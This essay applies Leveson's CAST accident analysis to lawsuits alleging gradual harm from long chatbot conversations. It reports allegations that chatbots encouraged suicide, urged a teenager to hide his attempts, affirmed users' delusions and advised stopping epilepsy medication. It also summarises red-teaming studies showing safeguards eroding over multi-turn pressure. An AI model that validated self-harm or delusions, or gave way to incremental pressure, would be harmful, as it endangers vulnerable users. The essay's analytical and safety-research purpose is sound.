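# Gradual harm in long chatbot conversations: feedback loops, unsafe control actions and the limits of event-based accident analysis

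## What is an event chain, and how does CAST explain an accident instead?

Several lawsuits concern people who died, or lost touch with reality, after weeks or months of conversation with an AI chatbot. The plaintiffs allege that the harm built up gradually, and often no single reply seems enough to explain the outcome. Someone investigating such a death still has to explain what happened and why.

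Accident investigators usually explain an accident with an event chain, a sequence of events in which each causes the next. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a newer method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), because she thought event chains could no longer explain accidents in complex systems. She had chemical plants and aircraft in mind, and it is an open question whether CAST can explain harm that accumulates in conversation. Much of the answer depends on what each method needs from a list of events.

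### How an event chain works

Leveson and Thomas (2018) use the example of a pressurised tank. Moisture gets into the tank and corrodes the metal, which weakens until the tank bursts at a certain operating pressure and throws out fragments that injure people or damage equipment. An engineer who explains the accident as this chain of events can quickly see how to prevent another by breaking the chain. The engineer could coat the metal, make it thicker, fit a diaphragm that gives way before the tank does, lower the pressure as the tank ages, or put up mesh to catch the fragments.

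The event chain works well for a tank, as Leveson (2011) acknowledges in *Engineering a Safer World*, but it leaves out conditions that affect whether anyone gets hurt. For example, the owners might be short of money and skip the planned cut in pressure, or they might rearrange the plant so that people now work beside the tank.

According to Leveson and John Thomas, the approach also assumes that each event depends only on the events immediately before and after it, that the parts of the system behave the same alone as they do together, and that there are no feedback loops. A conversation breaks the last assumption because each party responds to the other.

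Leveson's main complaint about event chains is that they leave so much to the investigator's choice. As early as 2004, *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* argued that a chain has no well-defined start. An investigator works backwards from the loss, stops at some point, and labels whatever is there the "root cause". Investigators may stop because they reach a familiar kind of event or something they know how to fix, or because they can't find more information, which tends to happen when they reach a human being. Sometimes they stop because the next step back would embarrass somebody.

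One of her examples is a 1994 friendly-fire incident over northern Iraq that brought down a US Army helicopter. The official investigators noted that its pilots had not switched to the required radio frequency. According to an independent account, their commander had told helicopters not to switch. Without that information, the pilots look partly at fault.

In June 1972 a cargo door came open on a DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, damaging the control cables. The pilot landed safely. Investigators recommended changes to the aircraft, but the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and settled for a fix to stop handlers forcing it shut. In March 1974 a cargo door opened on a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, the floor collapsed again, and 346 people died.

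Analysts choose the links between events as freely as they choose the starting point. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, Colombia, asked for clearance to use a radio beacon named Rozo, and the pilot then typed "R" into the flight computer. That selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven possible links between the request and the typed "R", any one of which would complete the chain. The pilot may have failed to check the new course, or the crew may have skipped the usual cross-check. The printed chart used "R" for Rozo, but the computer did not. The computer did not indicate that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest one. The airline had not trained its pilots on duplicate names, the company that supplied the charts and the database had not warned airlines about the differences between them, and no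 worldwide standard covered such databases.

The DC-10 story is good evidence that a badly chosen root cause can lead to deaths. It is weaker evidence against event chains themselves, because a chain traced back to the door's design would still have been an event chain, and an investigator at Cali was free to write down all seven links. Leveson in effect replies that nothing in the model prompts investigators to keep tracing causes back. I think her objection is strongest when the investigator is looking for someone to blame, as is often the case in a lawsuit.

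### Bhopal as a chain, and as a slow decline

Her third objection, that systemic factors drop out altogether, is the important one for gradual harm, and Bhopal is her main example. In December 1984 a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, released methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic chemical, into the surrounding city. Leveson cites 2,000 deaths as a conservative estimate, and other counts are far higher. Her version of the event chain has six steps:

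1. A worker washes out some pipes without a slip blind in place (a safety disc that backs up the valves in case they leak).
2. Water leaks into the MIC tank.
3. An explosion occurs.
4. The relief valve opens.
5. MIC escapes into the air.
6. The wind carries it into the populated area around the plant.

The company and the Indian government both blamed the worker. Union Carbide's lawyers later argued that someone had let the water in as sabotage. Whether they were right matters a great deal for liability but hardly affects Leveson's argument, which is about what the six lines leave out.

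MIC gives off a lot of heat when it reacts with water, so the operating manual required refrigeration to keep it at 5°C or below whenever there was any in the system. Managers had turned the refrigeration off to save money, and the MIC usually sat at nearly 20°C. They also raised the alarm threshold from 11°C to 20°C, and the staff stopped logging tank temperatures.

Demand for MIC had dropped sharply after 1981, and Union Carbide was pressing its Indian management to cut losses without specifying how. The plant halved its maintenance and operating staff and abolished the post of second-shift supervisor, who should have overseen the pipe washing. The person responsible for inserting the slip blind had not turned up for his shift. Two years before the disaster, a company audit team had found people cleaning filters without slip blinds, along with leaking valves and bad pressure gauges, but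 nobody made the changes it recommended. A year before the disaster, the chemical engineer who ran the MIC unit resigned over falling safety standards. The warning siren went off twenty to thirty times a week for various reasons, so people could not tell a real alert from the others.

Leveson concludes that the safety margin shrank "without any particular single decision to do so". She argues that even if someone had inserted the slip blind that day, something else would have set off an accident sooner or later. Nobody can test that claim, but a similar leak the year before, with much milder consequences, gives it some support. She takes the general idea from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher. He thought that many people doing their ordinary jobs under pressure to cut costs and produce more create the conditions for an accident, which a normal variation in one person's behaviour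 then triggers.

Turning off the refrigeration unit was also an event, and an investigator could add it to the list. But it did not cause the worker to leave out the slip blind, and the new alarm threshold did not cause the water to leak. Those decisions changed how much damage a leak would do. An event chain only links causes to their direct effects, so it has no good place for that kind of influence.

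### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative is an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. STAMP still includes failures and events, but as part of a broader account of whether anyone was keeping the system within safe limits.

A *loss* is the outcome to be prevented, such as a death. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss in some conditions, such as a runaway reaction in a chemical plant. A *safety constraint* is a limit on behaviour that keeps the system out of the hazard, such as a maximum pressure for a reactor. Losses happen when the parts of the system interact in a way that breaks the constraints.

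What enforces a constraint is a control loop, and the easiest way to see one is in an accident. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, goes through the explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, in 2014. Operators were restarting a reactor after a short maintenance stop, and part of the procedure was to warm it up with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Take one operator and one reactor:

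- The operator is the **controller**.
- The reactor is the **controlled process**.
- Turning the heat up or down is a **control action**.
- The temperature and pressure readings are the **feedback**.
- What the operator believes about the state of the reactor is the **process model**.

The operator always acts on the process model rather than on the reactor's real condition, and feedback keeps the two consistent. Software can fill the same role, in which case its process model is a set of stored values that it uses to decide what to do next.

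At Moerdijk the process model was wrong. Everyone, including the designers, believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst pellets in the reactor. Tests had once shown this, but the composition of the catalyst changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots, and the displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. The operators expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly, so they added heat.

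Gas built up in the reactor. An automatic protection system, designed to keep liquid out of the flare where the plant burned off waste gas, then closed the outlet to the flare. This also trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded. The safety equipment had worked as designed until the vessel failed.

That loop is only one of several. Managers control operators through training and work instructions, and regulators control companies through inspections. At Moerdijk, the operators had written the restart instructions themselves, without the experience to do so, and no safety expert reviewed them. The Dutch inspectors mostly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper. These controllers, their control actions and the feedback they receive together make up the *control structure*.

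STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the STAMP method for finding hazards in advance, supplies one more term. An *unsafe control action* is a control action that, in a particular context and in worst-case conditions, leads to a hazard. Withholding an action counts too. There are four types, and the Moerdijk examples here are only an illustration, since Leveson does not sort that accident this way:

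- **Not given.** The controller withholds an action that the situation needs. The operators did not use the manual trip switches that would have shut the process down.
- **Given.** The action itself leads to the hazard. They added heat when the reactor was already too hot.
- **Given too early, too late or out of order.** Tripping the reactor once the pressure had outrun the relief valves would have been an example.
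- **Stopped too soon or applied too long.** The warming went on while the gas was building up.

Under that definition, whether an action is unsafe depends on its context. Operators are supposed to add heat during a restart, so nobody could identify the dangerous instance from the action alone. They would also need to know the state of the reactor and what the operator could have known about it. The same could easily be true of a sentence typed by a chatbot.

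### The five steps of CAST

CAST applies STAMP to a loss that has already happened. Leveson set it out in nine steps in 2011, with a warning that investigators need not finish one before starting the next. Later guidance on the method groups the same work into five:

1. **Assemble the basic information.** Investigators define the system, the loss, the hazard and the safety constraints. They list the *proximate events*, meaning the events shortly before the loss, look at the physical equipment and controls, and write down the questions all this raises.
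2. **Model the control structure.** They work out who was supposed to control what, with which actions, and what feedback each controller received.
3. **Analyse each controller.** Starting with the controllers closest to the loss and moving up, they ask what each one did or failed to do, what it took to be true at the time, and why the action made sense.
4. **Look for flaws in the structure as a whole.** These include poor communication, two controllers who each thought the other was responsible, and controls that weakened over time.
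5. **Make recommendations.**

The list of events is thus one item in the first step. In the nine-step version it came fourth, after the control structure. Leveson similarly puts events, the "what", at the bottom when she sorts causes into three levels. The middle level is the conditions that produced the events, and the top level is the systemic reasons why nobody controlled those conditions. Events are usually specific to one accident, while the systemic reasons tend to recur across an organisation or an industry.

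Leveson's book shows how the event list is used in the rest of a CAST analysis. Its example is an invented chemical plant, Citichem, where water gets into a storage tank and starts a runaway reaction that kills more than four hundred people. The event list has 26 entries, from rain getting into the tank to medical teams arriving by air, and Leveson calls the analysis it provides superficial.

In the seventh entry, staff move a level gauge from the spare tank to the main one on the operations manager's orders. An investigator using CAST asks why he ordered it. He did not know that maintenance had found water in the main tank. He thought the spare tank was empty and would matter only in an emergency, which he considered unlikely. The plant had no spare gauge, a new one would take two weeks, and he was under heavy pressure to get the unit running. The resulting recommendations cover reporting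 channels, spare parts and a hazard check before anyone removes safety equipment. An investigator working from an event chain might record the move as the manager's mistake and go on to the eighth entry, and it would be hard to reach those recommendations from the event alone.

Step three of CAST is also meant to deal with hindsight bias. Leveson discusses a real spill in which a tank overflowed while the control room operator believed the inlet valve was closed. His panel showed it as closed, but the panel registered only that he had sent the command to close it, not whether the valve had moved. The official investigators wrote that he "could have" called up trend data and seen the flow. Leveson responds with safety researcher Sidney Dekker's distinction between data that were available somewhere and data that a busy person would actually have observed. Anyone who reads a complete chat log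 after a death has the same hindsight as the official investigators.

There is some evidence that CAST produces better explanations, but most of it comes from Leveson and her colleagues, who have an obvious stake, and it mostly concerns STPA, the forward-looking method. Leveson and Thomas claimed that in every comparison STPA had found all the accident scenarios that older techniques found, and many more. Eight years later, Leveson is more guarded. Writing about HAZOP, the technique most chemical companies use, she says that there have been very few scientific comparisons, that the published ones have methodological weaknesses, and that the teams using STPA were often inexperienced. She also praises the Dutch Safety Board for going well beyond a list of failures at Moerdijk, although its investigators wrote from the older point of view. Good investigators can therefore explain a great deal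 without CAST, and the case for the method is that it makes asking awkward questions a routine part of every investigation.

CAST applies to more than machinery. MIT lists a CAST study of destructive behaviour among sailors, which finds fault with resourcing, oversight, feedback and official assumptions about how resilient sailors are. The analysts paired CAST with system dynamics, a simulation technique, to identify the reinforcing loops that worsened the problem. The study is encouraging for research on psychological harm, but the pairing suggests that the analysts did not expect CAST alone to show how a problem reinforces itself.

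Gradual harm is therefore a more direct problem for event-chain analysis than for CAST. If an investigator cannot find events that caused one another, event-chain analysis cannot explain the harm. Even if much of the event list is missing, an investigator using CAST can still ask who was supposed to notice a person getting worse, what feedback they had, and what they believed.

The threat to CAST is smaller but still exists. Leveson suggests describing a human controller's process model at each important event in which that person took part, which assumes that someone can identify the important events. This was not hard at Bhopal, where somebody had switched off a refrigeration unit, or at Moerdijk, where somebody had changed a catalyst. Several months of friendly messages may contain no event that stands out as clearly as these.

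## How did harm build up in the reported cases?

Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from complaints, the documents in which plaintiffs set out their accusations at the start of a lawsuit. Complaints give only the plaintiff's side, and most of the accusations below have never gone before a jury. But the complaints include dates and excerpts from chat logs, and some defendants have answered them, which is enough to put the conversations in order and examine how gradual the harm was.

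### Sewell Setzer III

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a schoolboy in Orlando, Florida, began using it in April 2023, when he had just turned 14. According to the complaint his mother, Megan Garcia, filed in October 2024, within a month or two he was withdrawn, spent much more time alone in his room and gave up basketball. He talked mostly to a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and the conversations became romantic and sexual. Late in 2023 his parents sent him to a therapist, who did not know about the chatbot.

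Setzer told the character that he was thinking of suicide. Garcia alleges that the character asked whether he had a plan and kept returning to the subject. In late February 2024 he got into trouble at school, and his parents took his phone away. He found it several days later, on 28 February, and told the character he was coming home to her. It replied with encouragement, and he died shortly afterwards.

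PolitiFact notes that Character.AI denied the allegations. The company also told reporters that Setzer had rewritten some of the character's sexually explicit replies, which the product allowed users to do. If that is right, a genuine chat log can contain lines that the model did not produce.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. In October he used it to learn the driving rules. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the *First Amended Complaint* by their lawyers, Edelson PC, gives the most detailed account, with dates, of any of these deaths.

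In late autumn he began writing about loneliness and about feeling nothing after his dog and grandmother died. In December he told ChatGPT that he found it calming to know suicide was possible. It replied that many anxious people take comfort in the same thought. Over the next few months he asked about methods, and his parents allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed information, sometimes with crisis resources.

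By March he was stating the risk openly. On 10 March he asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal, and it answered that he was describing suicidal ideation. The lawyers count four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April, all of which he reported to ChatGPT, twice with photographs of his injuries. He told it that nobody else knew. On 27 March he wrote that he wanted his family to find out and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him to keep it between them. In early April he discussed his plans with ChatGPT. On 10 April it offered to help him write a note to his parents. He died the next day, a few hours after sending it a photograph of his preparations.

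The amount of conversation grew as well. His parents' lawyers say he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. In March he averaged 3.7 hours a day, often past two in the morning. They also say that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for risk, flagged 377 messages for self-harm, with the weekly number rising from two or three in December to more than twenty in April. The software gave the final photograph a self-harm risk score of 0%.

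ChatGPT's memory feature carries information about a user from one conversation to later ones. It was on by default, and Raine left it on. According to the complaint, it stored his age, his tastes and beliefs, and his remark that ChatGPT was his "primary lifeline". The lawyers allege that OpenAI had instructed the model to assume good intentions, and that the stored information therefore made its replies more personal but not more careful.

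### Allan Brooks and Stein-Erik Soelberg

Two other cases concern delusions. In one, Allan Brooks of Ontario, Canada, survived. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025), which a litigation group filed on his behalf, alleges that he used ChatGPT for emails and work tasks from 2023 and had no trouble for nearly two years, until the product changed without warning.

In August 2025 the New York Times published an account of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, based on a transcript of more than a million words. That May, Brooks had asked ChatGPT a question about the number pi. Over three weeks and some 300 hours, he came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting online payments. He asked more than fifty times whether this was real, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. He stopped believing it after he described the theory to another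 chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

Brooks's case was a delusional spiral, a run of conversations in which a user grows more confident in a false belief that the chatbot affirms. It developed much faster than the other cases but in the same small steps, because each reassurance gave Brooks a reason to make a slightly larger claim.

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Greenwich, Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. According to Legal Newsline, his estate's complaint mentions a divorce in 2018 and a struggle with alcohol. He turned to ChatGPT for advice, and it allegedly told him that he was not crazy and had uncovered a global conspiracy. He came to think that his affection had given the chatbot a soul. The estate alleges that ChatGPT later told him that his friends wanted to kill him, and that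 his mother was spying on him and had also tried to kill him. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had the memory feature switched on, which would have carried the same story into later conversations.

The estate's lawyers concede that Soelberg was "more than ready to believe" this delusional world, but they also say the killings would not have happened without ChatGPT. The moment when risk became explicit is harder to find than in Raine's case. According to an Associated Press report of December 2025, the chats that Soelberg had made public contained no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself. No one has reported any conversation between Adams and ChatGPT, and any contribution it made to her death came through her son.

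### Mathias Habib

The most recent death was that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. He had used ChatGPT for nearly three years for homework, cameras, hiking routes and classic cars, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). In January 2026 he decided to read the *Meditations* of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, a Stoic philosopher. He first asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult, because he wanted to avoid getting into something harmful.

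His parents say that over the next three months ChatGPT led him from Marcus Aurelius to Nietzsche, nihilism and existentialism, and described suicide in approving terms. The platform had stored his age, according to the family statement in LBCI's *عائلة ماتياس حبيب تقاضي OpenAI بتهمة التسبب بوفاته*. At about 2:10 a.m. on 30 March he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and it alerted nobody. He died on 22 April. His parents allege that on the night of his death ChatGPT helped him schedule an Instagram post to appear afterwards.

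The Iraqi broadcaster Alsumaria reports in *دعوى قضائية.. عائلة لبنانية تتهم ChatGPT بالمساهمة في وفاة ابنها* that the family learned about the conversations only after their son died. The family also says that Lebanese investigators found no mental illness or family conflict and named prolonged exposure to personalised philosophical discussion as a contributing factor. These findings would be important corroboration, but they reached the public through the family and its lawyers.

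Habib's use does not seem to have escalated as Raine's did. His father describes "a few conversations" over three months, which is hard to reconcile with the prolonged exposure that investigators reportedly found. If his father's description is more accurate, the only warning sign would have been the content of Habib's conversations, not the hours of use that dominate the Raine complaint.

### Was there really no triggering event?

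Summaries of these cases often suggest a slow slide with no trigger. The dated records are more mixed than that.

An accident investigator would record that Setzer lost his phone and got it back within days of his death, that Raine attempted suicide four times in two weeks, and the date and time at which Habib asked his question.

But not all of these are triggers. A trigger sets off what follows, and 23 days is a long time for a question to take effect. Habib's question is better understood as a sign of how far his thinking had already gone, and as a chance for somebody to step in. Raine's messages in March are similar. They reveal a danger that had been growing since the autumn, and nobody could explain them from the immediately preceding replies alone.

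However, although the months of earlier conversation may explain why Raine was at risk, they do not explain why he died when he did. He had talked of waiting until August or the first day of school, but he died in April, on a night when, his parents allege, ChatGPT had helped him take alcohol from their cabinet.

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, began using ChatGPT in 2023 to fix computers and gaming consoles, and later confided in it about her relationships. Her mother alleges in a lawsuit that Carrier expressed suicidal thoughts to the chatbot about 41 times between January 2024 and her death in July 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. These alleged warnings were spread over eighteen months, so it is difficult to call any one of them the turning point.

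Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had epilepsy. Her parents allege that in January 2026 ChatGPT drew up a plan for her to stop her medication within about 25 days, then dismissed the symptoms that followed. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* gives her estimated date of death as 12 February and the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. An event chain of advice, withdrawal of the medicine, seizure and death fits that allegation fairly well. But to explain why she took the chatbot's word over a doctor's, her parents also describe her growing reliance on it, with 10,761 messages in September 2025 alone.

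The logs do contain triggering events, so the claim that there were none is false. It is more defensible as a claim about how the risk began, because no single reply seems to have created the risk in the suicide and delusion cases.

### One transcript, two starting points

Leveson's criticism that an event chain has no natural beginning applies to the Raine lawsuit, where the two sides' accounts start about five years apart.

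The Raines say their son was hopeful and curious when he began using a chatbot for homework in September 2024, and that it validated everything he wrote and became his closest confidant. They argue that decisions by OpenAI shaped these conversations. They allege that in May 2024 the company replaced an instruction to refuse requests about self-harm with one to stay in the conversation. They also allege that on 12 February 2025 it took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content, after which their son's use rose sharply. The timing suggests that the February change contributed to the increase, but he might have written more anyway if he was getting worse, and comparing his use before and after the change can't show which explanation is right.

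OpenAI's account begins when Raine was about 11. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in a court filing on 25 November 2025, the company called his death a tragedy and said a "full reading" of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it. OpenAI says he told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he started using it. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* adds that, according to the company, Raine described asking people he trusted for help and being ignored, and had increased his dose of a medication that he said made him suicidal. OpenAI also argues that he broke its terms of use, which forbid asking for advice about self-harm, and that misuse of the product caused or contributed to his death.

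On 10 April, Raine told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI cites this as evidence that the risk existed before ChatGPT did. His parents' lawyers quote the same message because of the reply, in which ChatGPT told him that he did not owe his parents his survival and offered to help with the suicide note.

The two sides also disagree about the crisis referrals. OpenAI says that ChatGPT more than 100 times pointed him to crisis resources or to people he trusted. The Raines' lawyers do not deny that there were referrals, but they call them perfunctory and say the conversation simply carried on afterwards. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a reply that gives a hotline number and then answers the question counts as a referral but can still fail to protect the user.

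The lawyers say that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Raine did. That ratio is hard to interpret without the messages themselves, because a message urging someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, and a chatbot usually writes far more words than the person using it.

OpenAI's point about earlier risk is serious because it bears on what would have happened without ChatGPT. Its other main argument, about the terms of use, may matter to a court deciding liability, but it is less useful for explaining the death and resembles McDonnell Douglas blaming the baggage handler. A company that expects some users to ask about suicide still has to decide what its product will do when they ask. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, objected similarly that the boy had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

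The Habib case may depend on a similar choice. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that ChatGPT took him into philosophical conversations "unprompted". But he had chosen to read Marcus Aurelius, and a bright teenager could plausibly move on from there to existentialism. His father believes the app widened the discussion by suggesting new questions and lines of thought. Anyone with the complete log could easily check this by seeing who raised each new topic.

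### Where the litigation stands in December 2026

No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused any of these deaths. The Setzer case came closest to a trial. A federal judge let most of the family's claims proceed in May 2025, but in January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

Most of the private suits against OpenAI are in California. On 3 February 2026 the state courts brought a number of them before one judge in San Francisco in a coordinated proceeding, JCCP No. 5431. The proceeding included at least 18 suits by June, and OpenAI acknowledges in its *Update on mental health related work* that plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more.

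Adams's estate is suing OpenAI in state court, where judges later consolidated its claim with about a dozen others, and Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the state one, but he refused on 13 April 2026. His ruling concerned only whether both cases could run at once. However, he wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. An investigator using CAST would likewise have two losses to explain from one set of conversations.

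Florida then sued on 1 June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints over two days, the eight from states and five from private plaintiffs. Habib's parents brought one of the five. Two more came from Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that months of conversation with ChatGPT left them psychotic and that they are now recovering. Tech Justice Law expects all three complaints to join the San Francisco proceeding.

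The states' main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A state that proves the company misled the public may not have to prove that a conversation caused a particular death, so a win for the states would be weaker evidence of gradual harm than the headlines might suggest. Texas sued on 27 October, and The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) describes the suit as a consumer-protection claim. Wan's parents filed their suit the same day.

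OpenAI is also contesting suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. One victim's widow alleges that the accused gunman's conversations should have alerted the company. On 25 November 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked a federal court to dismiss the amended claims.

### What the transcripts leave out

Nobody outside the litigation has read all of Raine's chat history. OpenAI says the complaint quotes selected portions that need more context, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. PolitiFact's reporters saw portions that the family provided. According to their article, one of the most quoted replies, about Raine's brother knowing only the side that Raine let him see, ran to 384 words, while the published passage has about 40.

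OpenAI's account is also selective. Its public filing describes the parts of the record about earlier illness, medication and unanswered requests for help, and readers cannot check those either. In the Soelberg case, according to the Associated Press, Adams's estate complains that OpenAI would not give it the full history. Brooks's transcript is the main exception, because he survived and could hand it over himself.

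The Raines' complaint gives two dates for the exchange about what Adam Raine owed his parents. The introduction puts it five days before his death, while the detailed narrative puts it on 10 April, the day before he died. The difference hardly matters over seven months of conversation, but it matters a good deal to anyone trying to work out what came last.

Even a complete transcript would contain only what was typed. When Raine told ChatGPT that his mother had not noticed an injury, or that other people had ignored him, the log contains the account of a boy in great distress, not what the other people saw. The transcript also cannot show what he would have done without a chatbot, so the Raines and OpenAI have to argue that point from other evidence.

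It is also unclear how much of the record anyone at OpenAI saw at the time. The Raines' lawyers write that the company's systems tracked the crisis as it happened, but software can score a message without any person knowing about it. The lawyers also write that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" the warning signs, which implies that nobody ran one.

The cases resemble each other partly because lawyers who work on many similar claims tend to describe them in similar ways, starting with ordinary homework or office tasks, then the user confiding in the chatbot, then isolation. Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed about a dozen complaints against OpenAI before October 2026. Millions of people also start with homework and come to no harm, and their conversations never reach a court.

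## Do chatbots behave worse as a conversation grows longer?

On 26 August 2025, the same month Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In an example close to what the Raines allege, the company wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period might give an answer that breaks OpenAI's own rules.

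Companies rarely volunteer flaws in their products, so OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the problem exists. It doesn't establish how big the problem is, because the company gave no figures and did not define "long". OpenAI was also vague about the cause, writing only that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange goes on.

Conversations that go on for months often get darker. If a chatbot answers the 300th message badly, the cause may be the number of earlier messages, their content, or the difficulty of the 300th message itself. Something the chatbot stored from a different conversation could also have contributed. The cause matters to an investigator because a time limit on sessions would help if length is the problem, but would do much less about the other possibilities.

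### What a longer conversation changes

A chatbot's underlying model does not permanently learn from its conversations. For each reply, the software gives the model the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, and the model produces a continuation. The amount of text the model can take in at once is its *context window*. If a chatbot behaves differently in April than in January, and the company has not updated it, the difference must come from its input or from chance.

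That input has become much bigger. The original ChatGPT could take in about 3,000 words, so earlier material dropped out after a handful of exchanges, according to *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026). Some models can now take in more than a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

Models also adapt to the conversation so far, picking up the user's vocabulary, tone and assumptions. This is much of what makes them useful, but when the conversation has been full of talk about a secret discovery, it leads them to talk about the discovery even more. Nicholls and colleagues note that people who deliberately attack safeguards already exploit this by moving towards a forbidden subject in small steps, and suggest that a distressed user could have the same effect unintentionally.

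The chatbot's own replies are also part of its input, so once it has told a user that his theory is brilliant, every later reply has to follow on from that. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, suggest that early concessions make later ones more likely. They also point to evidence that models use information unevenly when the input is long, which could weaken the developer's opening instructions. They did not test either explanation separately.

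Because the model works only from the text, a researcher can give it a conversation it never took part in, and it will continue as though it had written the earlier replies. Several of the experiments below depend on this.

### What happens when the user keeps pushing

Salmani and Lewis ran the longest conversations of any of these tests with a simulated user. They tested three publicly downloadable models on two harmful requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. A separate program, Llama Guard, classified every reply as safe or unsafe.

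Depth is the number of messages from both sides, so a conversation with a depth of 101 contains 51 chatbot replies. The figures below are the percentages of replies that Llama Guard classified as safe.

| Model | Request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
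| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

Every model got worse, and most of the decline came early, rather than slowly after weeks of good behavior. The share of safe replies fell by 39 to 57 percentage points over the first six replies and by only 16 to 23 points over the next 45.

Llama Guard rated the simulated user's messages as milder over time, while the chatbot's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the earlier conversation was affecting the replies, since milder messages alone would be expected to bring better ones. However, a user can still pursue a harmful request through mild messages, and Salmani and Lewis do not claim that length alone caused the decline.

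A user trying to extract weapons instructions is also very different from a teenager in despair. The experiment is more relevant to the part of the Raine complaint about methods than to the part about loneliness.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, looked for what they call vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops, in which replies that seem supportive individually reinforce whatever is keeping a user unwell. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression, mania or psychosis, and wanted one of six things, such as reassurance or help with something risky. An automated judge scored each chatbot reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

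Average concern rose as the conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. But these conversations lasted ten exchanges at most, and the simulated user had instructions to steer the chatbot towards a failure and stop once it judged that one had happened. Stopping a conversation at its worst moment almost guarantees that it will appear to decline, so the trend probably overstates the effect of length. In some conversations concern stayed low throughout, and in others it rose and then fell. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 on a scale that starts at 1, so its behaviour can hardly have worsened.

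The most useful part for an investigator is an experiment on single replies. The researchers found the first reply that scored 7 or more in a conversation, replaced it with a safer version, and let the conversation continue from both versions. The replies after the safer version were about 0.4 points less concerning, and the difference did not fade significantly over the next five exchanges. The effect is small, but it is direct evidence that one reply can influence later ones.

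Accident investigators can rarely rerun an accident with one thing changed. Nobody could repeat the night at Bhopal with the slip blind in place, but someone with a chat log and the right version of the model could change one reply and see what the chatbot would have written next. They could not see how the person would have responded, though, and a simulated user is a weak substitute.

### Length or content?

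The clearest evidence that content matters comes from *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026), which simulated 16-turn conversations between six models and 30 fictional users based on features of 40 reported cases. Each user had a delusional version and a non-delusional version. Both became steadily more distressed and eventually expressed an intention to harm themselves or someone else. The two versions began with the same messages and ran to the same length, so length could not explain any difference between them.

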